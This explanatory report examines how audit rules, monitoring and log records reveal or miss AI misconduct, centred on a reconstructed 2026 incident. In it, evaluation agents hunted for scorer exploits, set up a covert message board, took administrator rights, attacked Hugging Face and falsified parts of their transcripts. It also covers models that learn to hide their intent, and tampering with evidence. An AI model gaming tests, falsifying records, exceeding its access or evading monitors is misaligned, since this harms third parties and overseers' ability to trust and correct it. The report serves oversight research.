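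Experiments so far give limited support to the idea that language models calculate in this way. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) compares real models with a simulated agent that always maximises its score. The agent reports how much each factor influenced an answer, and an auditor checks some of the factors. When the auditor was more likely to check factors with more reported influence, the simulated agent claimed that 36.9% of factors had no influence. When the auditor chose factors independently of the report, the agent reported every factor truthfully. Real models adapted much less, unless the researchers showed them tables of the rewards.

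An agency that audits only the letters its system marks as doubtful gives the system some control over its own audits. Auditing even a small random sample of letters as well could help. In the simulation, making a tenth of the auditing independent of the report was enough to restore truthful reporting to about 98%.

Plain instructions may influence models more than threats do. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, AI models worked on programming tasks whose tests they could pass without following the specification. In the registered experiment, a warning that someone would review the work deterred only one of the models, while one sentence stating the rule stopped the cheating in all of them. An agent that only weighed costs and benefits would have had no reason to respond more strongly to the rule than to the warning.

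Agents told about an audit may also see the auditor as someone who could help, rather than as a threat. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) tested a notice telling agents that a human auditor reviewed their shared chat. With the notice, agents posted twice as often about their own tasks, mostly to report a test that contradicted their instructions, and some addressed their messages to "the team lead". They also cheated slightly less, but that comparison was exploratory.

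None of this makes concealment unlikely. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, the agents could not alter their logs, yet 22% of their reports described rule-breaking code as compliant. Training can also reward hiding, even if a model never calculates an expected penalty. *Deviant Machines* (2026) compares AI incidents and finds no sign in them of classical deterrence, in which an offender anticipates punishment. But it cites a 2025 experiment by Baker and colleagues in which penalising "bad thoughts" in a model's reasoning led models to hide their intent and keep misbehaving. Training may therefore produce the concealment that Gans and Holden warn about, even when a model does not reason the way they describe.

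A larger penalty may not always be safer. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among AI systems and finds that too severe a penalty can favour systems that only appear to comply, because the check sometimes penalises honest systems by mistake.

Suppose that obeying a rule lowers a system's utility by 0.1, while faking obedience lowers it by 0.15 but always escapes punishment. The check wrongly penalises one obedient system in ten and misses one open violator in ten. Obeying is then the system's best option only if the penalty is between 0.125 and 0.5. Below that range, the system does better by openly breaking the rule, and above it, by faking obedience. A provider that wants to use a large penalty therefore needs very few false alarms or a way to make faking obedience less worthwhile.

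*Deviant Machines* recommends keeping the signals that training penalises separate from the ones that people monitor. If the agency's supplier trains the drafting system on reviewers' objections, the supplier should not also penalise the system for doubts that appear in its chain of thought. Otherwise the system may learn to leave those doubts out, and reviewers would lose a warning.

*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) uses a different mathematical model, of a large population of agents, and also finds that a more credible check gives them more reason to tamper with the evidence if they can reach it. As an alternative, it considers the honeytoken, a false database item that signals an intrusion when someone uses it. The possibility of touching one could make agents more cautious, though the model assumes a value for how likely they think detection is. The agency could add an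 invented tenant whose file no real case requires. But this would help little if the drafting system could delete the alert, so the agency should move its records out of the system's reach before it announces stricter audits.

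## Reconstructing an incident from logs: OpenAI and Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well two of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI had tried to cut the agents off from the internet and from each other, but some found a way to leave messages on a shared internal server. About 1,200 agents used this improvised message board, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into parts of its systems and copied private data. Many had tasks with no legitimate solution and were looking for another way to get a passing score.

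People then had to work out from records what had happened, and some of the agents had falsified parts of those records.

### How the two companies linked their investigations

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data. On 19 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool alerted the company to unusual activity in its own research systems. At first, nothing connected this activity with Hugging Face.

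While investigating the alert, OpenAI's staff found an account on another company's storage service where the agents had been keeping files. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials (keys that give access to accounts and systems) among those files and contacted Hugging Face again. The two companies found three matches.

| In OpenAI's investigation | In Hugging Face's investigation | What the match suggests |
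|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | Two of the same credentials, which Hugging Face had already replaced after the break-in | The incidents could be the same |
| The host name of the internal server that the agents had misused | The same host name | The attack involved OpenAI's systems |
| The outside account where the agents kept files | The same account | The same attacker was active in both cases |

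Matching credentials alone would have been weak evidence, because the agents had found some of their Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, where anyone could have copied them. The other two matches are much harder to explain by coincidence.

It also helps that two separate companies kept the records. The agents had gained extensive access to systems at both, so neither set was entirely safe from tampering. But an agent trying to hide the connection would have had to alter both sets, and a random fault in one would be very unlikely to produce three matches.

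For the final comparison, someone only had to check whether the same names appeared in both places. This required no judgment about how AI agents think.

OpenAI made the connection a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and partly by luck. The alert on 19 July was about later activity against OpenAI's own systems, and OpenAI says that activity played no part in the attack. Without the alert, OpenAI might have taken much longer to make the connection. Similarly, the housing agency's payments office and its bank could both hold evidence of the same wrong transfer for months before anyone compared their records.

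### The alert on 27 June

OpenAI could have intervened earlier. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, a monitoring tool flagged suspicious activity in the research environment. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using the shared server as a message board and as a route to other systems. The staff on call then advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

The monitoring worked, and staff correctly identified the source of the activity. The weak point was the decision that followed, which OpenAI reports but does not explain.

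On 4 July, heavy use by the agents made the server unavailable. Staff took it offline and replaced it after discovering that agents had obtained administrator rights. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know at that time about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication. But the staff who handled the June alert had identified the board more than a week earlier, and another internal team had noticed agents using one in late May. By 8 July, agents had started a new board on the replacement server.

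Stopping the June evaluation might not have prevented the attack, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face came from runs that started after 7 July. But before the tests could resume, someone would probably have had to explain what had changed, and that might have alerted the leaders to the message board.

OpenAI has since changed its procedure so that automated monitors, which read the models' reasoning and actions, are supposed to notify staff within 30 minutes of finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can confirm a false alarm within another 30 minutes. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in.

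That estimate was made in hindsight, and a faster notification would not have been enough on 27 June, when the alert did reach people. The new rule about pausing seems more important. It would require staff who confirm a severe alert to pause the evaluation instead of deciding whether stopping is necessary. The housing agency could apply the same rule to its queue of mismatches by holding each letter until a clerk confirms it is correct. If most alarms are false, though, staff under time pressure may get used to dismissing them.

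### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI also invited outside investigators, two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports their findings. They worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits and spoke in some depth with nine of its researchers. Their evidence included about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' full reasoning text, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the board.

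The two sides agreed on seven questions, including what the agents did, how they reasoned, whether they worked together and whether they tried to conceal their actions. OpenAI set the period, 26 June to 13 July. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, how well the safeguards worked, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies.

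The alert on 27 June falls within those dates, but the questions don't cover the response to it. Readers therefore have only OpenAI's account of the most consequential human decision in the case. The reviewers also saw only one transcript from before 6 July, when OpenAI replaced the server. For the ten days before that, they relied on OpenAI's assurance that they were not missing any critical steps.

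OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, except for a general description of the scope and terms. The reviewers' private version contained more than 100 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30, so the reviewers paraphrased the others they used. OpenAI also removed details such as how often the agents' working environments had restarted.

The report begins by stating that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers have to trust the reviewers on this, but they at least know that the reviewers saw the full evidence and vouched for the published version.

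### How return visits filled the gaps

Wijk and colleagues originally planned a single two-day visit. They started with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. OpenAI gave them about 200 more transcripts while they worked, and the full copy of the board arrived late on the last day. In their first draft, they wrote that they could not draw confident conclusions.

On 3 August, the reviewers proposed a broader set of data to OpenAI. OpenAI said collecting it would take substantial extra time and chose to proceed with the existing data, as long as the report explained its limits. It did invite the reviewers back to clarify how it had assembled the data and to continue their analysis.

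On the second visit, the reviewers tested whether the transcripts were complete. They drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the reviewers traced only three of those to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. It then collected a larger set of transcripts and invited the reviewers back again.

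| Visit | Transcripts | Estimated share of relevant activity | State of the investigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, later about 285 | Unknown | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | Roughly 30% | Better understanding of the agents' reasoning, but not of how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | Just over 90% | The reviewers traced the agents' joint projects and discovered falsified transcripts |

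How OpenAI selected the transcripts helps explain the difference. It had found the first set by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that could miss agents that helped in other ways. For the third visit, it searched the relevant test runs for any agent whose transcript mentioned the board's location. The reviewers could understand this simple rule and test its results.

When they repeated their test with 100 new messages, they traced 93 to the exact action that posted them and identified the probable author of six more. With a sample this size, the share they could trace to an exact action could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 97%.

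The message board was on a server that the agents had compromised, whereas the housing agency's drafting system cannot reach the mailing company's list of letters. The agents had administrator rights on the server by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board the next day. The reviewers saw agents try to delete messages but found no successful deletions. They thought it unlikely that the agents had materially altered the copy, though they could not rule it out. Any message missing from the board could not have appeared in the test sample.

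### When AI models analyse the evidence

Three reviewers had nearly complete data but could not read all of it. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each contained only one million, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 300 words a minute would need about 54,000 hours to read 1,300 of them, or roughly 27 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the analysis. They read selected passages and many of the messages themselves, but the model's agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis and often failed to highlight the most important findings. In one case, an agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and the reviewers did not notice for some time. In another, an agent invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

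The choice of model is also a concern, because about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The reviewers found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. For example, one attacking agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code with a harmless-sounding description, and the analysing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysing agent suggested that the first had overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

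This resembles Kim and colleagues' finding that models judged answers from similar models too favourably. Wijk and colleagues add that GPT-5.6 Sol might have deliberately misled them. They noticed no case of this but were not confident that they would have noticed one.

Conclusions about the agents' motives depend on this analysis more than some others do. OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions to the test tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information about how the automated scorer worked. They had an analysing agent classify 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It judged that about 60 mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' transcripts. The reviewers had no time to inspect these classifications carefully, and many agents showed both motives,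 so the evidence does not firmly support either report's emphasis.

The evidence about impossible tasks is stronger because it depends less on interpreting an agent's reasoning. OpenAI counted 198 tasks, 22% of the total, that no model had solved in its tests. These made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board. According to both reports, such tasks drove agents to look for ways to cheat.

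The reviewers could have planted known errors and measured how many their analysing agents caught. A model from another company could have given a second opinion, although OpenAI would have had to let it read confidential transcripts.

### Whether the reports conflict on falsified transcripts

Wijk and colleagues report that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts showed a result that did not come from the command the agent appeared to have run. All the cases the researchers found were small and easy to spot, and the agents seem to have been testing the method.

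OpenAI acknowledges that agents tried to tamper with their records but says that no attempt it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see".

OpenAI does not specify which logs it means. If it means the transcripts that the reviewers read, the two statements conflict, because some of those transcripts contained false results. But its graders and monitors may use a separate record that does not contain the false results. No grading program read the transcripts to check for cheating, although the agents believed that one would. The reviewers guess that such a program would have read the same transcripts they did.

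The statements would also be compatible if OpenAI means only that no agent changed or deleted an entry after the software recorded it. Wijk and colleagues looked for such changes and found none that succeeded. An unaltered log can still contain a false result, as with the housing agency's hash chain.

The two reports therefore do not necessarily contradict each other, but OpenAI's statement does not establish that the transcripts were accurate. OpenAI received drafts of the outside report before both reports appeared on 26 August, and its own report does not address the 7% figure. The outside reviewers did not see OpenAI's report in advance, and their task did not include checking its claims. OpenAI could settle the question by naming the logs it means and comparing them with the 96 falsified transcripts.

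The 7% figure is probably too low, because the reviewers found the 96 transcripts with an automated search that missed several cases they already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the board. They did not measure what share of the falsified transcripts the search caught. If it caught 70%, for example, the real number would be about 137, or 10.5% of the total.

Neither report can rule out successful tampering that left no trace. When an agent's environment restarted, the transcript could lose recent activity, and some agents tried to trigger a restart for this reason. The reviewers saw no sign that any had succeeded by 13 July, but a successful attempt could have erased its own evidence. They argue that agents would probably have left behind clumsier attempts before managing to hide one completely. This argument is reasonable for the period they studied, but the agents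 gained further access to OpenAI's systems afterwards.

The agents' reasoning text helped expose the falsifications. The agents made little effort to disguise this text, and after one test an agent wrote excitedly that the false result had replaced the real one. The falsifications would have been harder to catch if the agents had also disguised their reasoning.

### Objections to the terms of access

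OpenAI had too much control over this review by the standards Brundage and colleagues propose for AI audits, because the agreed questions excluded the company's own response. The reviewers also had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure, so they had to request data and rely on the company's description of how it collected the data. They could not question the research model that led the attack either, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it.

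Another objection is that METR has an interest in being invited back. It took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 in free credits to run GPT-5.6 Sol. The credits went towards the investigation, so they matter less than METR's need for a good relationship with the companies it studies.

Wijk and colleagues admit that they did not want to discourage AI developers from inviting outside investigators after future incidents, and that this affected their judgment during drafting, editing and negotiations over redactions. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions. They also consider it valuable for outsiders to arrive early, and they praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts.

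Readers can't verify how much these considerations softened the report. It contains findings that OpenAI had little reason to welcome, such as the falsified transcripts, and OpenAI deserves credit for providing the data that revealed them. But the reviewers needed the company's invitation to return after their first visit, while an auditor with a legal right to the records would not have. If OpenAI had not invited them back, nobody outside the company would have known about the falsifications.

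### An investigation from public records alone

Investigators without access to a company's records face different limits. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the security company Asymmetric Security spent 48 hours studying other reported incidents using only public data. In these incidents, OpenAI agents had targeted the Australian government and other organisations between March and September 2026.

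The team could reconstruct some of the activity because the agents had used public web services that keep their own records. One service published reports on the pages it opened. Web archives held copies of some requests, and a preserved page from a public wiki showed an agent asking for Australian health data. The agents reached test versions of several organisations' websites, including that of the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Some of these sites returned data, all of it already public as far as the team knew. The agents also looked for files that might contain private information, but the team found no evidence that those attempts succeeded.

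The absence of such evidence is not very reassuring, because some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. Majid and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the agents had gained access to sensitive data.

The team could not establish the agents' intent either. It seemed plausible from the requests and a few messages that the agents had started with research tasks, possibly as part of an evaluation, and had looked for ways around their restrictions when they could not get the data. The METR and Redwood reviewers could compare the agents' actions with the accompanying reasoning text, but they still disagreed with OpenAI about which motive was strongest.

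To find out more, investigators would need OpenAI's transcripts and the affected organisations' server logs. The transcripts might show what the agents were trying to do. The server logs, if the organisations still have them, could show what their websites sent back.
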